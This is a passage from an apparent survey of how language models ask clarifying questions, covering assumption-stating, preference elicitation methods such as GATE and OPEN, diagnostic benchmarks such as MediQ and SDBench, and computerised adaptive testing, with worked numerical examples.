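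Developers can avoid some wasted questions by telling the agent what to do before asking. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software for a simulated client, instructs the agent to inspect the existing code and files first. The agent should then ask about decisions that affect its next step, preferably one topic at a time, instead of starting with a general questionnaire about the whole project. It must also treat the behaviour of existing code as evidence, but not proof, of what the client wants.

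### Stating an assumption and continuing

A model can also choose the most likely reading, tell the user what it has assumed and carry on. Suppose the model in the dinner example is 70% sure and writes, "I've booked somewhere quiet, but I can change it." If the user always notices a wrong assumption and correcting it means a loss of 2, the expected loss is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is less than the loss from asking. If she notices only half the time, and otherwise the party ends up in the wrong restaurant (a loss of 10), the expected loss is 0.3 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10) = 1.8, and asking is better. Stating an assumption therefore suits work that is quick to redo and easy to check. Asking is better before a long or irreversible action, such as deleting files, though questions can also change how carefully users check the result.

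A wrong assumption can waste a lot of work when a research agent searches for sources and writes a long report. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied what such agents do with incomplete questions. Wen and colleagues first looked at how three junior researchers reworded their questions after an unsatisfactory report. The details most often missing from the original questions were limits such as a time or place, followed by precise technical terms and preferences about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks.

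The tests covered GPT-5.4 with search tools and two smaller models trained for research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch. When all three kinds of detail were missing, the agents showed no sign of noticing in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and benchmark. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two asked in at most 2%. When agents noticed a gap but didn't ask about it, they stated an assumption and continued.

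On one of the benchmarks, the agents' scores for meeting the original information need fell by 60% to 65%. But their citations supported their claims about as well as before, so a user could receive a well-sourced report on the wrong question. For example, one question was about using a drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved.

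In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that hadn't noticed the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may overlook mild gaps, where a guess is usually right, and recognise the more serious ones, where any assumption is risky. The scores therefore don't show that stating an assumption does harm. They also leave out its main benefit, which is that the user can correct it. A fairer test would have the same agent ask about a gap in one run and state an assumption about it in another, and measure both the user's time and the quality of the final report.

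## How can a model learn a person's preferences by asking?

A person's preferences are harder to learn than the secret object in 20 Questions, because the person may not have formed them yet, may be unable to describe them, or may apply them differently in unusual cases.

Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let Me Clarify* that people may discover what matters to them only after seeing their description put to use, and may change their minds along the way. Descriptions can also be wrong. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, a study by Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), one participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted an address ending in ".edu". Even a correct description can leave out a lot. Someone who enjoys articles about tennis may follow the professional tour or may want a better serve, and knowing either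 wouldn't be enough for a model to predict whether that person would enjoy a satirical piece about tennis.

The calculations in earlier sections assume that the target θ stays the same while the model asks questions. If a question prompts someone to form a preference, their earlier answers may no longer describe what they want. Researchers also have no record of a real person's true preferences to compare with the model's conclusion, as they did for the simulated users in BED-LLM's film test, who each had a written profile. Researchers therefore usually ask people to make some choices afterwards and test how well the model predicts them.

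### Asking in ordinary conversation

The simplest approach is to prompt a language model to ask a person about their preferences, then have it predict their decisions from the conversation. Li and colleagues call this generative active task elicitation (GATE). In their main experiments, the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 both asked the questions and made the predictions. The researchers prompted it to ask whatever would reveal the most, but didn't use a program to calculate information gain.

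The study tested three kinds of question. An open-ended question might ask which hobbies a person enjoys and why. A yes-or-no question might ask whether the person likes reading about health. For the third kind, GPT-4 made up a test case, such as an article on fusion cuisine, and asked whether the person would read it.

For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. In the article task, two further groups labelled real articles as interesting or not. One group saw random articles, and the other saw a varied set picked by a program.

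| Task | What GPT-4 had to predict | Test cases | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content recommendation | Whether the person would read an article | 16 | 183 |
| Moral reasoning | Whether the person would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in a given situation | 28 | 121 |
| Email validation | Whether the person would think an email address looks well formed | 54 | 84 |

Each participant used one method on one task for up to five minutes, then judged all the test cases. GPT-4 read what the participant had written and estimated the probability of a "yes" in each case. Its score was the probability it had given to the participant's actual answer. If it estimated an 80% chance that somebody would read an article, it scored 0.8 for a "yes" and 0.2 for a "no". The main measure was the improvement over GPT-4's guesses without any information, added up over the five minutes, so methods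 that learned quickly scored higher.

Open-ended questions did significantly better than all the alternatives in content recommendation, better than written paragraphs in email validation, and about as well as the paragraphs in moral reasoning. In the first version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) reported that yes-or-no questions beat written paragraphs in all three tasks, although the study was too small to establish this for moral reasoning. Counting all question types, they found that GPT-4's questions beat the paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons on the measure that rewards speed and in six of ten on the final score.

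Much of the questions' advantage came from speed. They generally still did better after five minutes, but the differences were not always statistically significant. In email validation, the questions also looked better by comparison because the written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. Only the made-up test cases significantly improved predictions over having no information in that task.

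Participants rated how mentally demanding their method was on a scale from 1 to 7. They generally found answering questions at least as easy as writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to label examples or say yes or no. People who wrote paragraphs overestimated how much they had covered. After they saw the test cases, their average rating of their own coverage fell from 5.3 to 3.9 out of 7 in content recommendation and from 5.4 to 4.8 in moral reasoning.

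Asking people questions might also change their preferences. To check for this, Li and colleagues compared the test answers of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had written paragraphs, and found no effect. But they compared only the share of each group that said yes, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

The results depended partly on which model made predictions from the conversations. With GPT-4o, open-ended questions still did better for articles but did worse for email addresses. One participant said that an address doesn't need a dot after the @ sign, and GPT-4o then predicted that this person would reject "user@domain.edu", as if the dot were forbidden.

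Mixtral, an open model, did about as well as GPT-4 in the article task, but it tended to get stuck on one topic. After one person mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, it asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the person asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as a way to build resilience in a disaster.

### Keeping preferences in a separate model

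An explicit preference model is a program that keeps a numerical estimate of what a person likes and updates it after each answer. It can calculate when more questions about the same topic would do little to improve the estimate.

*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) tested an early version of this idea in a simplified web shop. A simulated user wanted one of ten similar products, such as phone cases. GPT-4 proposed eight yes-or-no questions and judged which answers fitted each product's description. The program asked the question expected to leave the least uncertainty (entropy) about which product the user wanted, then ruled out every product that didn't fit the reply.

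In 150 shopping tasks, this method did better after three questions than two prompted versions of GPT-4 did after four. Ten equally likely products have an entropy of 3.32 bits, so even three perfect yes-or-no questions can't always identify the right one. The method also did better when the score gave partial credit for a similar product. But GPT-4 played the user and knew the exact product to look for, so the task was closer to 20 Questions than to finding out what somebody likes.

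*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the user wants one particular item. In its method, OPEN, the target θ is a list of weights, one for each feature an item can have. A large positive weight means the user strongly likes the feature, and a negative weight means they dislike it.

GPT-4 first names ten features, such as whether a news article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. Each feature's weight starts with a prior centred on zero, but the prior is wider for features ranked higher, where people are likely to differ more. The program then considers pairs of options, where each option has two features. Ten features give 45 such options and 990 pairs. The program picks the pair with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question with an invented example of each option.

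### One update, step by step

To learn from a choice, OPEN needs the probability that a person with given weights would make it. It uses the Bradley–Terry model:

p(A chosen over B | θ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

U is an option's total value, the sum of its features' weights. If both options have the same value, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The larger the difference, the closer the probability of choosing the higher-valued option gets to 100%.

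To learn how somebody chooses trains, a model might ask whether they would prefer a cheap, slow train or an expensive, fast one. The cheap train has the feature "low price" and the fast one has "short journey". OPEN represents its belief as many possible sets of weights, which Handa and colleagues call personas. This example uses three personas, all equally likely at first. The person chooses the cheap train.

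| Weight on low price | Weight on short journey | Chance of choosing the cheap train | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 33% | 59% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 0 | 2 | 12% | 33% | 8% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. The average weight on price rises from 1 to 1.51, and the average weight on journey time falls from 1 to 0.49. If the same choice came up again, the program would now assign a 69% probability to the person choosing the cheap train.

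Suppose the person then picks the fast train. The Bradley–Terry model allows for some randomness in every choice, so the program doesn't treat this as a contradiction. The probability of the persona with equal weights rises to 54%, and the other two end up at 23% each.

The question about the two trains had an expected information gain of 0.32 bits. Asking whether the person prefers a cheap, fast train to an expensive, slow one would have gained nothing, because all three personas choose the better train with 88% probability. OPEN avoids such questions by giving both options the same number of features.

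Three personas would not be enough to cover thousands of possible weights. If OPEN kept the same personas throughout, almost all the probability could end up on a few of them. To prevent this, OPEN fits a bell curve to the reweighted personas after each answer and draws a new set from it.

### Which approach predicts people better?

Handa and colleagues compared OPEN with free conversation in a study with about 40 people per version. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then made 15 choices, each between two New York Times articles. As in the GATE study, a version's score depended partly on how quickly it learned.

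The full version of OPEN predicted people's choices best. GPT-4 did worse when it read the answers to OPEN's questions and made the predictions itself, so the explicit weights helped even with the same questions. Letting GPT-4 choose the comparisons also made results worse, which suggests that the calculation helped to select questions too. But OPEN still needed the language model to turn the comparisons into ordinary questions. When participants saw them as lists of features instead, their answers became much less useful, and one reported being "thoroughly confused".

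When GPT-4 made the predictions, its open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons, including those that OPEN had selected. OPEN still did better overall because it used explicit weights, but it could learn those weights only from choices between two options, not from free text.

OPEN's advantage may be smaller with current models, because GPT-4 was poor at drawing conclusions from answers and reasoning models have since improved at this. An explicit model can also be too rigid. In the flight experiment on Bayesian teaching, a trained language model predicted people's choices better than an exact program did.

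The extra calculation did not make OPEN harder to use. Participants reported similar mental demand for all versions, including open-ended conversation. Some found GPT-4's open-ended questions repetitive, and one wrote that the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'".

Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the features by importance, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly. Even a ranking taken from OPEN's results did worse than OPEN's exact weights. A traveller may rank price above journey time, but that doesn't show whether saving ten pounds is worth an extra hour. Choices between options provide evidence about such trade-offs, which people find hard to put into numbers.

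### Learning the preferences of a group

A shop or a city council may want to know what people in general prefer, so it can put each question to many people. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, treat the target as the share of people who would choose each of several products. A question shows some of the products and asks for a favourite. If θᵢ is the overall share for product i, the probability of choosing it from the set q is

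p(i | q, θ) = θᵢ / Σ θⱼ

where the sum runs over the products in q. With two products, this is the Bradley–Terry model in another form.

A question that lists more products can provide more information, but people may be less likely to answer it. Fukuda and Inoue therefore multiply each question's expected information gain by the probability of getting an answer. Suppose a question with seven products would gain 1 bit, but only 30% of people would answer it. A question with three products would gain 0.5 bits, and 80% would answer it. The discounted values are 0.3 and 0.4 bits, so the shorter question is better.

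During the survey, the program learns the response rate for each question length by counting how many people answer. If someone doesn't answer, the estimate of the group's preferences stays the same.

Fukuda and Inoue tested the method in a simulation with seven products and 100 questions, without a language model. The final squared error was 0.0119 with the discounted measure, 0.0130 with random questions and 0.0152 with ordinary information gain, so ignoring the chance of silence was worse than choosing questions at random. A faster search that checked only 80 of the 120 possible questions did about as well as the full search, with an error of 0.0117.

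The method assumes that the response rate depends only on the number of products. In a real survey, people may skip a question because it is embarrassing or because they dislike everything on the list. If people who favour one product are less likely to answer, the estimate will be wrong no matter how many questions the program asks.

### Turning vague words into measurements

OPEN's features can be fairly concrete, but people often describe what they like with words such as "original" or "interesting". Holter and colleagues call a description soft if it has many valid interpretations. An original essay, for example, might have new ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure.

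The Attrify system turns such a description into a small program that measures the attribute in every text in a collection. To estimate softness, Attrify has a language model write ten ways to measure the attribute, then calculates how much they differ. If the softness score is at least 65 out of 100, Attrify asks a clarifying question. Between 30 and 65, it proposes programs and then asks for clarification. At 30 or below, it proposes programs and invites the user to suggest something else. For 50 descriptions of school essays, the softness scores correlated at 0.74 with people's average ratings of softness.

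This resembles active task disambiguation, which compares several programs that fit a request. But a programmer usually knows what the right program should return, while originality has no correct measure for the system to recover. Even after settling how to measure originality, a teacher may not have revealed how much it should matter relative to clarity.

Holter and colleagues recruited 41 people to define attributes for collections of essays and analysed data from the 32 who passed an attention check and finished. Each participant spent 15 minutes with Attrify and 15 with a chatbot that proposed programs at every turn. Ratings did not differ significantly between the two systems on how well participants could express themselves, how much control they had or how much effort it took. Twelve preferred Attrify, 16 preferred the chatbot and four had no preference. The order mattered more than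 the system, as 20 of the 28 people with a preference chose the one they had used second.

Attrify did produce less repetition. Participants accepted fewer attributes on average with Attrify than with the chatbot (7.8 versus 10.2), but fewer of them were near-duplicates (0.8 versus 2.1).

More conversation did not reliably make a description more specific. Between consecutive answers on the same topic, softness rose 46% of the time and fell 48%. One participant explained "strong reasoning" in increasing detail, asking for evidence, credible sources and a good synthesis of the findings. The softness score rose from 39 to 62, probably because each requirement could mean several things. Explaining a preference can reveal distinctions that nobody had considered, whereas a correct answer in 20 Questions never adds candidates.

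### Checking and correcting what the model inferred

People can inspect what an explicit preference model has learned. OPEN can show the weight of every feature and how uncertain that weight is, and its predictions follow directly from those numbers. After a free-form conversation, the user can reread the messages but can't see what the language model inferred from them.

A prompt can partly make up for this. In one method tested in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a language model asks one question per turn and then writes a profile that rates each preference from 1 to 5 and cites what the user said as evidence. A user could correct the profile, but a second language model would still have to interpret it and might not follow the ratings exactly.

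People can also correct the program during the questioning. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), the program shows people in plain language what it would infer from each choice, and they can confirm or edit the inference. Their edits help set the weights. In the train example, the program might infer that the person cares more about price than time, and the person could reply that journey time matters just as much. A single choice doesn't show that the person only narrowly preferred the cheap train, so a correction like this may save several questions.

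Some preferences don't fit a list of weights. Somebody may care about journey time only when travelling for work, but OPEN gives journey time the same weight on every trip. *GUIDE* (2026) adds rules for such conditions. Comparisons, rules and free-text statements all update the same preference model, and the program asks whichever kind of question has the highest expected information gain. It also looks for highly ranked options that break one of the user's stated rules. Such a conflict may mean that the rule has an exception or that the weights are wrong. People can describe their preferences in their own words and inspect the record that the program keeps.

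People may not check that record carefully, though. In the study by Holter and colleagues, participants accepted about nine in ten of the proposed attributes, each presented with a description of how the program would measure it. Yet 63% of the programs relied on fixed lists of words, and 38% scored more than half of the essays in a test as zero. Some of those programs may still have measured what the participant wanted, since most essays should lack a rare quality, but the high acceptance rate is weak evidence that they did.

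Holter and colleagues suggest showing people the rankings or recommendations their definitions produce. A teacher may not notice that a program for "vivid writing" only counts adjectives, but would probably notice if a dull essay full of adjectives ranked first.

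## How do models question their way to a diagnosis?

Unlike the answerer in 20 Questions, who knows the target, a patient usually doesn't know which disease they have. Patients can describe what they feel and remember, but they can't supply a blood count or a scan. A model that helps with diagnosis therefore has to combine patients' reports with test results, and decide when to ask another question and when to order a test.

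Tests differ widely in price and risk. A question takes a few seconds, while a biopsy costs money, takes days and can injure the patient. Some mistakes are also worse than others. An unnecessary brain scan for a migraine is a waste, but sending home someone with bleeding in the brain can kill them.

In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 people who come to a clinic with a bad headache have bleeding in the brain, and a scan always finds it. Each scan counts as a loss of 10, for its price, radiation and delay, and each missed case as a loss of 1,000. Scanning everybody loses 10,000, and scanning nobody loses 20,000. The doctor could instead ask whether the pain reached its worst within a minute, and scan only the people who say yes. If 80% of the people with bleeding say yes, and 5% of the others do, the doctor scans 65 people and misses four cases. The loss is 650 for the scans plus 4,000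 for the missed cases, or 4,650, which is less than half the loss from scanning everybody.

However, if each missed case counts as a loss of 5,000, the four missed cases alone add up to 20,000. The doctor should then scan everyone regardless of their answers, so asking the question has no value.

Researchers wrote programs for this kind of reasoning long before language models existed. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, trace the idea to a 1968 system for kidney disease, which was followed by others for pathology and trauma care. Some performed as well as experts, but they were never widely used, partly because specialists had to supply the probabilities linking each finding to each disease. A language model has already learned much of this from text, but it still has to obtain the facts about the patient.

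### Turning exam questions into interviews

A medical exam question usually gives all the relevant facts in one paragraph. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turns two collections of such questions into interviews. The model being tested plays the doctor. It starts with the multiple-choice question and the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and has to ask for everything else.

In one case, a 40-year-old woman has trouble falling asleep, a poor appetite and tiredness, and the model must choose the best of four drugs. The details withheld from the model are that she has become irritable and hopeless, has lost 8.8 pounds and drinks a glass of wine instead of eating. These details suggest depression, but a model given only the first three symptoms might pick a sleeping pill.

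A second model plays the patient. It works from a list of single facts taken from the record and answers each question with the relevant ones. With this method, the record supported 89% of the statements in the patient's replies, compared with 56% when the model answered freely from the whole record.

At every turn, the questioner decides whether to answer or to abstain and ask a question first. In the basic version, a single prompt lets the model do either. In the best version, the model first rates its confidence three times on a five-point scale, giving its reasons each time, and the program averages the ratings. If the average is too low, the program uses a separate prompt to show the model its ratings and reasons and have it write a question.

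The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 on the larger collection.

| What GPT-3.5 had to work with | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the options | 36.7% |
| Age, sex and main complaint | 45.6% |
| The same, and permission to ask | 42.2% |
| The same, with the confidence check | 50.2% |
| The whole record | 55.8% |

Allowing the models to ask questions lowered their accuracy by an average of 11.3% compared with answering straight away, and in most cases they asked none. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, scored 55.4% in the basic version. The confidence check recovered about half of the accuracy GPT-3.5 had lost by not seeing the whole record, but Li and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best, which makes the result look slightly better than it is.

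GPT-3.5's questions obtained useful facts, but the model couldn't use them well in the form of a dialogue. When the researchers removed the repeated questions from its conversations and rewrote the rest as a paragraph, accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points, to slightly more than the model had scored without asking questions. Llama had the same trouble using answers in Battleship.

The written reasons affected what the model asked more than when it asked. In one conversation, the model noted that the patient had listed current medicines but hadn't mentioned liver disease, then asked about yellow skin and dark urine. Asking every patient the same number of questions worked less well, because accuracy dropped once that number got too high.

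These models are all very old now, but researchers still use the benchmark because each of its parts can be replaced separately. *ALFA* (2025), a study on training models to ask better clinical questions, uses the same small Llama model for the confidence check and the final answer, and changes only the model that writes the questions. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the questions, as in the MediQ test of AR-BED.

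MediQ is still a multiple-choice exam. GPT-3.5 got more than a third of the answers right without any information about the patient, while guessing among the four options would get a quarter right, so the options themselves contain clues. The simulated patient also reports physical examination findings as readily as symptoms, so the questioner never has to decide whether a test is worth its cost.

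### A case file that opens on request

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft removed the answer options and put a price on the evidence. Their Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) uses 304 cases that *The New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025, chosen by the journal because they are difficult and instructive. Each case begins with a few sentences about the patient. In one, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, and antibiotics haven't helped. The questioner, a doctor or a model, can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis.

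A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file, including the diagnosis. It follows rules written by doctors and releases only what a request would reveal in a real clinic. It gives the result of a scan or other test, even one that would settle the diagnosis, only after the questioner orders that exact test. The Gatekeeper does not interpret results, and it rejects vague requests, so the questioner must order a "CBC" (a complete blood count) instead of "blood work".

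No published case contains the result of every test a questioner might order. At first, the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" to requests for missing results, but this revealed that the questioner was on the wrong track. The Gatekeeper now generates a plausible result that fits the rest of the case, without labeling it as invented. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies, with both real and invented results, flagged eight as possibly problematic and found none that gave the diagnosis away.

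Another model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 counts as correct, because the questioner has named the right disease and the treatment would stay largely the same. Doctors checked 112 of these verdicts and disagreed with five, four of which they thought were too strict.

### How SDBench counts costs

A doctor's visit costs $300 and covers questions and physical examinations. The questioner may ask as many questions in a row as it likes, and the visit ends when it orders a test. A questioner that asks ten questions, orders a blood test and then asks two more pays for two visits and the blood test.

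To price the tests, a program translates each order into the standard billing codes that American hospitals use. It then looks up the codes in a price list that a large US health system published in 2023. This works for more than 98% of orders, and a language model estimates prices for the rest.

The researchers use money as a rough stand-in for all the burdens of a test, including delay and discomfort, but a cheap procedure can be dangerous and an expensive scan harmless. Because the benchmark charges per visit, additional questions are free once a visit has begun. This favours a questioner that interviews the patient thoroughly before ordering anything, which is often good medical practice, though a real patient in pain may not tolerate thirty questions.

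### Five doctors played by one model

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) works through such cases by having a single language model play a panel of five doctors who debate what to do next.

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Lists the three likeliest diagnoses with their probabilities and updates them after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best distinguish between the leading diagnoses |
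| Dr. Challenger | Looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could disprove it |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks that the test names are valid and that the panel doesn't contradict itself |

After the debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests, or gives its diagnosis if it is certain enough. In one version, the panel also sees the estimated price of each test and can cancel the order.

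The first two roles do in words what BED-LLM does by calculation. Dr. Stewardship takes price into account, and Dr. Challenger guards against the true disease being missing from the list of three.

Nori and colleagues show the difference this can make with the case of a patient hospitalised for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. From the first round, the panel, also played by o3, considered poisons available in the hospital. It asked the patient about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a test for toxic alcohols confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

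### The 2025 results

The table gives the results on the journal's cases. All the versions of MAI-DxO use o3.

| Questioner | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

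The panel's main benefit for o3 was a 40% reduction in cost. Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.9%, but this gain was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average gain across all the models tested was 11 percentage points.

Spending less on tests can also mean missing the right diagnosis. The weaker models working alone spent less partly because they thought of fewer diseases, and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed the right one. Combining several panels costs $4,788 more per case than the version with a budget and gets 5.6 more cases right in every hundred, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether this is worth paying depends on how much the missed diseases would have harmed the patients, which SDBench doesn't measure.

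The 21 doctors in the study practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. All were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. They worked through a text chat without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI, because the researchers feared the doctors would find the published cases online. On average, they spent about 12 minutes, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests per case. The best doctor got 41% of the cases right. In practice, a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist.

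The doctors saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the table shows the models' results for all 304. The models tended to do better on those 56, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap between the doctors and the models. Most of the 56 cases were published after the models' training data ended, so the models can't simply have remembered the answers.

A more important limitation is that every patient in the benchmark is seriously or unusually ill. A system that suspected a rare disease in everybody would do well on it but cause great harm in an ordinary clinic, where many patients need no treatment. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false alarms.

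### The *Science* study of October 2026

Microsoft published a larger version of the work in *Science* on 22 October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The larger study addressed two of the objections to the earlier comparison by letting some doctors consult reference materials and by adding more typical patients to the benchmark. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) describes the added cases as 325 records of emergency department admissions, which the researchers turned into interactive exercises like the others.

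| Cases | Doctors without references | Doctors with references | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases | 22% | 36% | 83% |

MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of the emergency cases correctly, and the doctors diagnosed 47%. The doctors did better on these more ordinary patients than on the earlier cases, while the system did about as well as before, so its lead narrowed from 47 percentage points to 33.

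EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that textbooks and online references raised the doctors' score on the hard cases by 14 points. References don't give doctors more access to the patient, so much of what the doctors lacked was knowledge of rare diseases. The overall scores can't separate this knowledge from skill in asking questions. A study could separate them by giving the finished interviews to a different diagnostician, as Arnould and colleagues did with their murder mysteries. If doctors reached the right diagnosis from MAI-DxO's questions and test results, their success would be due to its choice of evidence.

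The researchers found that the two sides gathered evidence differently. According to ICT&health, the system asked more about patients' medical backgrounds before choosing any tests. A version designed to save money still got 81% of the hard cases right, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with.

The study did not include teams of specialists, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. Microsoft plans to test the system on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters story, the test will take place in emergency department waiting rooms, where staff decide who needs care first. Doctors will assess the same patients independently. Microsoft gave no start date, according to EconoTimes.

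### AMIE and real patients

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a language model system built for talking to patients. It has to get clinical facts from people who describe their symptoms in their own words and may be worried or vague, whereas the Gatekeeper in SDBench answers in precise clinical language.

In the original study, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), actors played the patients in 149 cases from Canada, Britain and India. For each case, an actor consulted both AMIE and a primary care doctor by text chat, in random order and without being told which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. But the comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they weren't used to seeing patients by text chat and couldn't examine them or hear their voices.

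*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE with real patients who had come to an academic primary care clinic with urgent concerns. AMIE took their histories and suggested possible diagnoses while a human supervisor followed each conversation live and could step in. Most patients completed the conversation, and the supervisors never had to stop one for safety reasons. Patients and clinicians received the system well.

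This feasibility study is the first step beyond simulation, but it mainly tests whether the procedure can work. The absence of safety stops is reassuring about a supervised system in one clinic. It doesn't show how often AMIE would miss a dangerous disease without supervision, because dangerous diseases are rare and a small study may contain none. Larger comparisons with ordinary care would be needed to measure that.

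### When the public describes the symptoms

Most people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms use a general-purpose product without a clinician watching. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, and the others used whatever source they would normally use at home.

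| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The participants with a chatbot did no better than those without one. The models clearly had the knowledge, so it was lost somewhere in the conversation.

Part of the problem came from missing information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message left out some relevant facts. A doctor would expect this and ask. In two of the conversations, people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A single question about how suddenly the pain began, like the one in the headache example, might have prevented the second reply.

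The transcripts allow a rough estimate of how much such gaps mattered. When given the full description, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversations with participants, GPT-4o did so about 66% of the time, and only about a third of the participants' final answers included one. Roughly half of the total drop of about 60 points therefore happened before the model named a relevant condition, and the rest happened afterwards.

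Facts that the model didn't ask for and the participant didn't mention can explain at most the first half of the failures, and probably not all of it, since models also misread facts they have. In the second half, the model had named a relevant condition, but the participant didn't adopt it, often because the model listed it alongside others. Better questions might help a little there too, because a model with more facts can commit to one explanation instead of listing several.

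The three models date from 2024, and current ones may ask more. The participants worked from a written description rather than an illness of their own, so they couldn't notice a symptom it didn't mention, and they had less reason to press for an answer than somebody in pain. But the trial still shows why a high score in SDBench doesn't establish that a model can help patients at home. In SDBench, the questioner makes the final diagnosis itself and the Gatekeeper answers every clear request, whereas a patient at home decides what to mention and whether to believe the reply.

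## How can a model find out what a student knows?

Students often can't say what they don't understand, so a teacher has to infer it from their answers to exercises. Computerised adaptive testing, which chooses each exercise based on the student's earlier results, automated this decades before language models existed. Major admission tests such as the GRE and GMAT have used it. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905.

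### Matching the exercise to the student

In the simplest version, the hidden target θ is a single number, the student's ability, and each exercise has a difficulty b on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The probability of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve as ability increases, passing through 50% where ability equals difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry formula from the earlier discussion of preferences, with a student and an exercise in place of the two options.

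Test developers estimate each exercise's difficulty in advance from other students' answers. During the test, a program estimates the student's ability after each answer and picks the exercise with the highest Fisher information, which measures how sharply an answer distinguishes between nearby levels of ability. *CodeGENCAT* (Feng, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) explains that Fisher information equals p(1 − p) for this curve. Suppose the program estimates a student's ability at 1 and has three exercises left.

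| Difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 0.8 | 55% | 0.248 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.105 |

The program picks the second exercise because the student will probably solve the first and fail the third even if the ability estimate is slightly off. Fisher information adds up over the exercises, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 requires a total of 4, which takes 16 perfectly matched exercises or about 38 like the first or third.

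Guessing makes an answer less informative. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of answering a multiple-choice exercise with four options correctly, and a quarter of the students who don't know the answer guess it correctly. The Fisher information is then 0.11, compared with 0.25 for an exercise with no guessing and an otherwise identical curve.

Fisher information also depends on the current estimate, which may be far off after one or two answers. Zhuang and colleagues describe an alternative that uses a range of abilities around the estimate. After t answers, the range extends 3/√t on each side of the estimate, so the distance on each side shrinks from 3 after the first answer to 1 after the ninth.

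### What a single number leaves out

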